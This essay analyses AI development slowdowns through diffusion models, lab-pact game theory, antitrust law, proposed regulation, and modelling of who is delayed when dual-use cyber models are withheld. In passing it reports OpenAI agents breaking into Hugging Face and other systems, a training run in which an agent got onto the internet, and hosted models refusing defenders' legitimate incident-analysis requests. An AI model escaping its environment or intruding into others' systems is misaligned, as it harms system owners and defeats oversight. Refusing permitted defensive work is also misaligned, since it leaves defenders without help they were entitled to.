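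In Gan's calibration, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. He didn't measure this share but derived it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a rival about six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a halted leader. In the constant-speed version, the share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

A lot depends on that share. In the full model, AI speeds up research and computing power doubles every six months. With diffusion at 81%, the leader can stay ahead by devoting 0.86% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. With diffusion at 41%, the same formula gives about 9%. The AI Futures Project's rule would leave 5%, which is comfortably enough in the first case but too little in the second.

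The equation probably also exaggerates how much a pause delays the spread of models already on sale. It assumes the follower learns more slowly when the leader stops, even if the follower hasn't yet caught up with what the leader has released. A real follower can keep distilling a released model at full speed whether or not the leader is training a successor. A slowdown should have more effect on capabilities that the leader hasn't released yet.

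The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan simulates a rival that keeps racing while the US adopts different rules. A 12-month US pause used for safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A cap on monthly risk raises it to 97%, and a rule that companies may use only older models for research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the US most near the end, when its AI is most dangerous and the rival has time to catch up. The probabilities come from an assumed scenario and aren't forecasts, but the comparison suggests that a domestic slowdown should be designed to account for others developing AI.

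### When both sides stop

An agreement with China would avoid that problem while it lasted. But chips keep arriving during a pause, and a country that secretly resumes training can use all of them. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it starts cheating after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, although the gap in capability hasn't changed.

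The other side therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. That date depends on invented values. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost means the agreement can't start. The shrinking warning time is a more reliable result, since it follows from the growth in computing power. It would hardly affect a six-week pause, but it would matter for the "extra year or two" Amodei wants.

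### What would make a slowdown reach the public

A US slowdown delays public capability most when Chinese companies depend on US models, and other policies are changing that dependence. New US chip controls weaken these companies' own research. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, remote access to foreign data centres supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips supply another fifth. Losing both would set China back by a bit less than one doubling of computing power, or nearly three months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that China's lag behind the US could grow to nine months, though that estimate also includes the crackdown on distillation. In the longer term, the controls also push China to make better chips itself.

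Stopping distillation would put Chinese companies further behind now, but a later US slowdown would then delay them less, because they would no longer be training on the outputs of US models. ByteDance has already accepted falling behind in order to become self-sufficient. Amodei wants both an end to distillation and a slower frontier. He may still be right to want both, because a larger lead leaves more room to slow down.

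The open-weight lag also depends on whether companies publish their weights. Epoch AI notes that companies keep changing their minds about this: Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to them after DeepSeek's success. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the lag would grow even if US companies continued at full speed. It could also shrink if a company that had taken the lead decided to publish.

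Distillers can learn from whichever strong model is still on sale, so a slowdown has to include nearly every frontier company to delay the models that follow. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks while OpenAI and Google keep to their schedules, Chinese companies can distill OpenAI's or Google's models instead. Public capability could then be delayed by a few days or not at all.

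## Whether a pact can hold without law

A company that slows down loses customers to any rival that doesn't, so each member of a pact has a reason to leave it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory term for a situation in which two parties would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

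### Two labs

Suppose labs A and B decide every quarter whether to slow down or race. The scores below are invented and combine profit and safety as each lab's managers value them.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. So A races either way, B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Promising to slow doesn't help if neither loses anything by breaking the promise.

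Playing repeatedly can help. Suppose each lab slows for as long as the other does, and races forever once it catches the other racing. A cheat then gets 5 in the first quarter and 1 in every later quarter, instead of a steady 3. If d is the probability that the competition continues for another quarter, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d,

which means d has to be at least 1/2.

That assumes the other lab notices within a quarter. If it takes k quarters, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/2, so with a delay of three quarters d has to be at least 0.79. A lab that expects automated AI research to settle the race soon will have a much lower d, so the pact is most fragile when the capabilities its members fear are close. Detection is already a problem, as OpenAI said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards,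 according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Penalties work even if the labs play only once. A fine worth more than 2 points makes slowing the better choice whatever the other lab does. If an enforcer catches only half of all cheats, the fine has to exceed 4 points.

This is only a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone is the best outcome for the lab that does it. Managers who fear that racing would end in disaster for their own company too might value racing alone at 2 instead of 5. Each lab would then slow if it were sure the other would, so the labs would need reassurance more than the threat of punishment. Company heads often talk as if this were their situation, and outside evaluators could provide some of the reassurance. But reassurance would not be enough if even one lab were less worried and still preferred to race alone.

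Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. That could easily persuade a rival to publish a safety report, but it is much less likely to persuade one to give up months of progress. Amodei also says the method works best for the company in the lead, and thezvi objects that racing to stay in the lead makes everyone else race too.

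### A third lab that hasn't signed

Suppose labs A and B could both release a model with a certain hacking ability in month 0 but agree to wait until month 12. Lab C, which hasn't signed the pact and publishes its weights, reaches the same ability in month 9. A and B keep their word, but anyone can download a model with that ability three months before A and B release theirs.

The public gets a capability as soon as A, B or C releases it, and the pact controls only A's and B's release dates. C might take longer without A's and B's models to learn from, but better monitoring of A and B would not bring C into the pact.

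C can also break up the pact. Suppose C takes business from A and B while they both slow, so that each loses L points per quarter. With detection after one quarter, d now has to be at least (2 + L)/4, which is 0.75 if L is 1. If L is 2, A and B do no better by slowing together than by racing together, so they have no reason to keep the pact however much they trust each other.

### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

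In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies later joined them. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and report what their models could do, but they did not promise to slow development.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also get zero, so the scores may understate what the companies did. But a rival deciding whether to trust them would have lacked the same evidence.

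The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 come closer to a slowdown pact. Sixteen companies signed, and four joined later. They agreed to publish limits on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. Each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether a model exceeded them.

METR counted 12 companies with a published policy of this kind in 2025. Zhipu signed in Seoul but was not among them. It later published GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that never refused to build an exploit in CAISI's test. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

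Anthropic went further than most labs in 2023, when its own policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company removed that commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In terms of the two-lab game, Anthropic promised to slow down whatever B did, then withdrew the promise when B got close. It was open about the change, which is better than secretly breaking the promise, but rivals now know that it will revise a commitment that is hard to keep when it is under pressure.

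According to Axios, Anthropic in June became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. That month, it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would never slow down.

### What the pauses covered

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each paused without waiting for the other. Altman told reporters in July that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

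The September pause was broader. OpenAI had already stopped the training run in which an agent got onto the internet. It then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. (Inference means running a model that has already been trained.)

| Pause | What stopped | What its terms left running |
|---|---|---|
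| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and the largest planned run, until 28 August | Other kinds of training, and models already on sale |
| OpenAI, from September | Training and testing of the most capable models, and their use with tools | Less capable models, and use without tools |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research, and models already on sale |
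| Anthropic, 14 days after training each frontier model | Use of that model in research to make later ones more capable | Its use in alignment, safety and security work |

OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it would decide for itself when that was. By 1 December AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had either resumed by then or finished that model before the pause.

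In a prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have slowed, yet each did so without a promise from the other. Each had its own reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's systems, and another incident could have harmed the company more than losing a few weeks of training. Anthropic wanted to protect its weights from theft, which also protects its lead. UA.News reports that it now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and is gradually replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. These pauses show that companies will stop briefly when they think it's in their interest, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would keep stopping for the sake of a pact.

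Outsiders also can't easily check Anthropic's pause. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The best evidence is the share-sale document Anthropic filed on 26 October, which already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A company that misleads investors in such a document risks liability under securities law, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic did move something.

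Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day. If investors do reward labs for slowing down, slowing is worth more to a lab than the two-lab table assumes.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six American companies signed in September, is the nearest thing to a joint agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

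1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. It gives an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. It works with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
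4. It appoints an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they identify.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that their agreement doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The agreement does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

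These terms include no penalty for a company that breaks them. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

US consumer law might provide a little enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about their practices, as it has over broken privacy promises. But it would be hard to prove that a company had lied about having "robust" controls.

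The accord could still prevent accidents. If OpenAI had met the accord's first term in July, its agents would not have got into Hugging Face. But all six companies can keep every term while training as fast as they like, Meta could publish a powerful model's weights the next day, and no Chinese company signed.

Washington's other voluntary scheme screens new models under the executive order of 2 June. Newsday (2026) reports that developers can decline to take part. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework that governs the screening. Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether a participating company has met the framework's terms.

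### Competition law

The promises that would do most to keep a slowdown pact in force are also the most likely to be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts normally condemn a bare agreement among competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering its benefits, but they weigh benefits against harms for other arrangements, such as joint research or technical standards. A pact to delay the release of better models would limit what the companies sell and how fast they improve it, so a court could well treat it as a bare agreement to limit output.

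Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that Congress, not the competitors, must decide whether competition is good for public safety.

In a 1969 case that more closely resembles a slowdown pact, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces smog, and they settled. Although the carmakers were allegedly holding back a safety improvement and the AI companies would be holding back a danger, in both cases rivals promise not to get ahead of each other in technology.

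In game theory, cooperation lasts when each company says it will slow only if the others do, checks on them and punishes cheats. This makes the legal problem worse, because price-fixing cartels do the same things and prosecutors treat them as evidence of an agreement. A company that pauses alone is legally safe, but one that publicly offers to pause if its rivals follow takes more legal risk. In 2010 the FTC accused U-Haul, a truck-rental company, of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. U-Haul settled, although nobody claimed that the competitor had agreed.

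In July, Altman worried that companies pacing AI might appear to collude, which is a real legal risk. He could still safely ask for government help, because a doctrine dating to a 1961 Supreme Court decision lets companies lobby together even for rules that would reduce competition. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' letter, which asks only for government action.

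A friendly administration could promise not to prosecute companies under antitrust law, but it couldn't stop customers from suing for three times their losses. Only Congress could remove that risk completely. The existing Defense Production Act offers narrower protection by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement under government supervision. But the government would have to sponsor the agreement, and Trump opposes slowing down. The antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for in September, which would make a voluntary pact possible, therefore also depends on the government.

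### The case for law

Amodei concluded in November that voluntary action is not enough. He argues that a single company backing out of its commitments can endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is the problem of lab C, and a law would solve it for every lab under the country's jurisdiction.

He wants a federal law built on five principles:

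1. Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it. They would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the authorities could block a release.
3. Outside evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside each company.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The regulator could extend the wait, with narrow exceptions for safety and security work.
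5. The regulator would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of a model that crosses one without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle limits the speed of development directly. UA.News reports that Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power companies use to increase capability, but preferred thresholds. Thresholds let a company with good safeguards keep going, but they require the regulator to measure both the danger and the safeguards well, which is harder than counting chips.

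In June Amodei compared this kind of regulation to the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which aircraft are tested before they carry passengers. The comparison fits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a developer can take a hosted model out of service like a faulty aircraft, while the test before release is the last chance to stop an open-weight model.

In July Anthropic called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. It noted favourably that recent industry proposals would exempt weaker models from startups and universities. It says it has never wanted to ban open-weight models, and that tests should determine whether they pose more risk than closed ones. This is fairer than a ban, but the same tests would be harder for open-weight models to pass. A hosted model might pass because its classifiers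 block dangerous requests, while an open-weight model has to be safe even after users remove its safeguards.

thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that its audits would have teeth. He doesn't know how to write a rule for risk reports that a company determined to evade it couldn't get around. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. He also says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. A law could compel access, though somebody would still have to decide which secrets an evaluator may see.

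Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. His company, Anthropic, has been less clear in its lobbying about whether states could go further. In October someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's chief lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones.

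Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban could stop frontier AI development in the US, but most of the hacking described so far didn't require anything close to superintelligence.

### OpenAI's proposal

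The limits in OpenAI's November statement would depend on how capable AI is compared with people. At each capability threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going further. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people can monitor what the model is doing. Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI thinks perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each of N successive tokens a probability p, its perplexity is

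exp(−(sum of ln p) / N).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. At a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2.

Calculating the number takes little compute, and it changes smoothly as models improve. But it depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledged that companies calculate it differently, which makes comparisons hard.

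A bigger difficulty with hacking is that reinforcement learning can make a model better at writing exploits without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in the danger they pose, so a pact would have to rely mostly on the other tests.

UA.News points out that OpenAI's statement doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The statement therefore addresses the labs' problem of agreeing on what counts as slowing, but not enforcement.

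### Laws already in force

Some enforceable rules already exist. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it does not exempt open-weight models in the class. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

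California, New York and Illinois also have AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three laws, and that it is now time for more binding rules.

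| Measure | Legally binding? | Can an authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No |
| California, Illinois and New York | Yes | No, they mainly require disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| Amodei's five principles | If Congress enacts them | Yes, before training or release |
| OpenAI's proposal | It doesn't say | It doesn't say |

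The size of the penalties matters as much as their existence. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The EU's 3% fine would be $1.5 billion for the same company, and of the two, only the EU fine could plausibly change a decision about a frontier model. California's law may have more effect through the disclosures it requires, since rivals, investors and courts can hold a developer to its published framework. How much developers disclose will depend on choices the state is still making, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to influence AI governance well beyond California.

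No law yet in force limits how fast companies can develop frontier AI. Such a law would face the objection that China would catch up. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei's answer is to tighten controls on China at the same time, and that he has asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. These controls might preserve the US lead, but they wouldn't let an American regulator inspect a Chinese model before its release.

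### Weights published abroad

A US or European court can order a Beijing company to stop publishing a model, but it has little power over a company with no property or staff in its territory. Even if the company obeyed, users who had already downloaded the model could share it through file-sharing networks that have no owner to sue. The EU's power to withdraw a model can therefore stop companies from offering it, but can't remove the copies people already have.

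Testing before release could prevent a model's publication, but only the Chinese government can make testing compulsory for Chinese models. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger China too.

Domestic law can still regulate the businesses that make open-weight models easy to download and run. Hugging Face, where many developers publish their weights, is an American company, and Congress could require it to remove a model that failed a test. Such a law might face a challenge on free-speech grounds, as the encryption rules did. Congress could also bar cloud companies from offering the model as a service. A ban would affect the largest models most, because few attackers own the ten or so data-centre chips that Kimi K3 needs. But attackers could still rent chips abroad, or rent them at home without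 saying what they plan to run.

Large domestic users are also easy to regulate. A government could stop its agencies, contractors, banks and hospitals from using a model that hadn't passed its tests, which would give foreign developers who wanted those customers a reason to submit to testing. But attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, as Anthropic objected when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on businesses using Chinese open-weight models. Small models are even harder to control, since someone can run GPT-OSS-20B on a gaming computer without a cloud company or an employer's permission.

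## Whom withholding a model delays

A lab that withholds a model delays only the people who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Some of them are attackers, but others may be defenders, such as a hospital's IT staff or the volunteers who maintain a free program. Commey (2026) works out mathematically which group waits longer and when the delay is worthwhile in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

A lab that has already finished a dual-use model can keep it under controlled access, give it to selected defenders for a while and then publish the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them at once with almost no restrictions.

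Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model's weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through middlemen or use a foreign model. Ordinary defenders, the many organisations and maintainers who protect software, often lack the money or contacts to do any of this. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get.

### The wait for a substitute

If the lab restricts its model, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ_S per year. Defenders do the same at a rate of λ_D. The average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

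If a group has several independent routes to a capability, their rates add up. An adversary who would need five years on average to steal the weights (a rate of 0.2 per year) and 16 months to get a foreign equivalent (0.75 per year) has a combined rate of 0.95 per year, which is an average wait of about 13 months. Every new developer of strong models can therefore shorten the wait. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling how AI is developed and spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it also impedes beneficial uses.

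To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each has the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ, access t years from now has a weight of e^(−ρt). A group that gets a substitute at time T and keeps it forever has total discounted access of

e^(−ρT)/ρ.

T is random, and the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). The expected discounted access is therefore

A = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

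Discounted access, A, increases with λ, because λ/(λ + ρ) equals 1 − ρ/(λ + ρ) and the subtracted term shrinks as λ grows. Adversaries therefore have more discounted access than defenders under restriction exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's values and ρ = 0.35, A is about 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders.

Immediate access would be worth 1/ρ, or 2.86, to either group. Under restriction, adversaries lose 27% of their possible access and defenders lose 33%. Restriction therefore delays both groups, but defenders more, although defenders still find a substitute first in about 42% of cases.

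One can also ask how much a release would add by a particular date. After t years, a group still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−λt), so immediate release adds an expected

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the capability is to that group. After one year the probability is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders. The result reverses if defenders have the better routes. With λ_S = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries. It can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack. With λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5 and a capability five times as useful to adversaries, release adds 0.68 to them and 0.61 to defenders, although adversaries find substitutes four times as fast.

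Model restrictions delayed Hugging Face's response to the July break-in. Commey recounts that its staff first asked commercial hosted models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused requests containing real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to do this, which a small hospital might not. But one incident isn't enough to estimate how often hosted models refuse defenders' requests or how long most defenders take to find an alternative.

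The assumption that attackers' and defenders' waits for a model are independent fits theft better than it fits an open-weight release, which reaches everyone at once. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, both groups could download them on the same day. They then differed in how easily they could run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), which a state agency can get more easily than a volunteer maintainer can.

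### Attackers with no other route

Opportunistic attackers almost never find a substitute for a withheld model, so releasing it gives them capabilities they would otherwise mostly lack. If there are enough of these attackers, withholding the model can be worthwhile even when sophisticated adversaries would quickly find a substitute.

Suppose that, a year after the decision, the capability would let defenders prevent 100 break-ins a year and let sophisticated adversaries commit 100. At Commey's rates, immediate release would account for about 50 of the prevented break-ins and 39 of those committed, a net reduction of about 11. If release also let opportunistic attackers commit another 5, the net reduction would be about 6. If it let them commit another 50, release would cause about 39 more break-ins than it prevented.

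This group can be large, because current agents do much of the work for unskilled users like the one who broke into 14 companies.

Opportunistic attackers are also the reason to put safeguards on an open-weight model, even though experts can remove them. Commey assumes that safeguards stop no sophisticated adversaries, deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and reduce the model's value to legitimate defenders by 13%. Safeguards are worth having if they prevent more harm by deterring misuse than they cause by obstructing defenders. They could easily fail that test if someone removes them and posts a convenient copy for others to download, because they would then deter far less opportunistic misuse.

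### When release does better than control

In a simplified, linear version of his calculation, Commey finds that controlled access is better when λ_S is below a threshold and publishing the weights is better when it is above.

Let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. Let K be the advantage of control over release if those adversaries could never find a substitute. They can find one, though, so under control they still do a share λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) of the harm H. The remaining advantage of control is

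K − H × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ).

This equals zero when λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) = K/H. Writing θ for K/H, the threshold is

λ_S* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

The next table uses Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and sets H at 100. The values of K are invented.

| Control's advantage if adversaries never find a substitute (K) | Threshold rate per year | Release is better if adversaries' average wait is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | None | Any length |
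| 50 | 0.35 | Under 34 months |
| 75 | 1.05 | Under 11.4 months |
| 90 | 3.15 | Under 3.8 months |
| 100 or more | None | Never |

In the first row, the benefits of release are so large that it is better even if control would keep the capability from adversaries forever. In the last row, control is better even if adversaries already have an equivalent, because it still prevents a lot of opportunistic misuse or some permanent loss from being unable to recall the weights. Showing that a foreign government already has the capability therefore removes that government from the comparison, but doesn't settle whether to release the model.

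K also depends on what defenders do with the model. A thousand independent maintainers may protect more software than ten selected companies with the same tool, because they cover different programs, languages and organisations. The more protection they add, the lower the threshold, but access to the model only helps if they put in the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe that when attackers and defenders both invest little in cybersecurity, further investment by both tends to help the attackers.

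### Whether defenders finish in time

Giving the model to selected defenders first might avoid this choice. Commey counts such a defender window as successful if the defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes.

Suppose selected defenders finish deploying at a constant rate μ, and the window lasts τ years. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute then is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up every moment from 0 to τ gives

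μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders beat the adversaries if the window never closes. The second part lowers that chance to account for the window closing.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries take three months (λ_S = 4), and the window lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is about 0.11, and a window that never closed would raise it only to 1/9. A year of exclusive access can therefore provide very little protection.

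His main calculation assumes much faster deployment, taking 4.8 months on average (μ = 2.5). If adversaries wait 5.5 months on average (λ_S = 2.18), a three-month window succeeds 37% of the time, a six-month window 48%, and an unlimited window only about 53%. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise the last figure to 70%, so once the window is about six months long, helping defenders work faster improves the odds far more than extending it.

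Assuming constant rates makes these figures fairly pessimistic, because it gives adversaries a good chance of finding a substitute in the first few weeks. If every adversary needed exactly 5.5 months and defenders kept the same random deployment times, the chance of success would be 68%. A fixed delay might be more realistic if adversaries have to wait for another developer to train a model, but less realistic if they can steal the weights.

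The 5.5 months is the midpoint of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured between release dates, not a measure of how long adversaries wait for a substitute. Adversaries can get around a hosted model's safeguards on its first day, or steal a model before anyone releases it. They may also have to wait long after an open-weight release, since using published weights still takes computing power and technical skill, as *Beyond Release* (2025) points out. A substitute for one task may be useless for another. For example, Kimi K3 never took full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, so a group that needed to do this was still waiting.

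In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about defender windows. They model the work on each flaw in weekly steps. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. They estimated each step's chance of success in a given week by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts who studied the models' test results.

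The next table converts their estimates into average times, leaving out the route that starts from the patch.

| Defender uses | Attacker uses | Patch ships after | Exploit is ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both attackers and defenders the better model speeds up attackers more, because they have fewer steps to complete and Mythos improved most at finding flaws and writing exploits. Giving it only to defenders puts them ahead. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best period of defender-only access for Mythos was about 168 days. When they varied the estimates at random, some period of defender-only access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which new model they considered.

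However, they assume that attackers stay on the older model for the whole window. At Commey's constant rate, with an average wait of 5.5 months, an adversary would have a 63% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. The two results don't conflict much, because early access helps defenders a lot only while attackers lack an equivalent. Nobody has shown how long attackers go without one.

### What the results depend on

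Commey also compares all four policies in a fuller calculation, where a large gap between adversaries and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. With his main set of values, a defender window of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. He warns against taking the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. But the ranking shows that faster substitution by adversaries doesn't automatically favour immediate release.

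He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a defender window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The next table shows how often controlled access was best when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adversary substitution | 25.3% | 12.9% |
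| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| One-time losses from failures of controlled access, such as a break-in at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

The number of opportunistic attackers changes the result more than the speed of substitution does, although critics of restraint emphasise speed most. The wider benefits of access, such as privacy and competition, have little to do with hacking but matter at least as much as the speed of substitution.

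These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose, not probabilities that a policy is right, and they change a lot with the ranges he allowed. When he narrowed every range, controlled access was best in 7.7% of the combinations. When he widened them, it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. In the original set, nearly 7% of the results were close to ties.

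Better data would help more than further combinations. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different kinds of defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long it takes to turn access to a model into tested, deployed protection.
4. How many attackers can act only because a public release makes it easy, and how much harm they do.
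5. How much extra protection comes from having more defenders take part, and whether it costs more to turn a capability into attack or into protection.
6. How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

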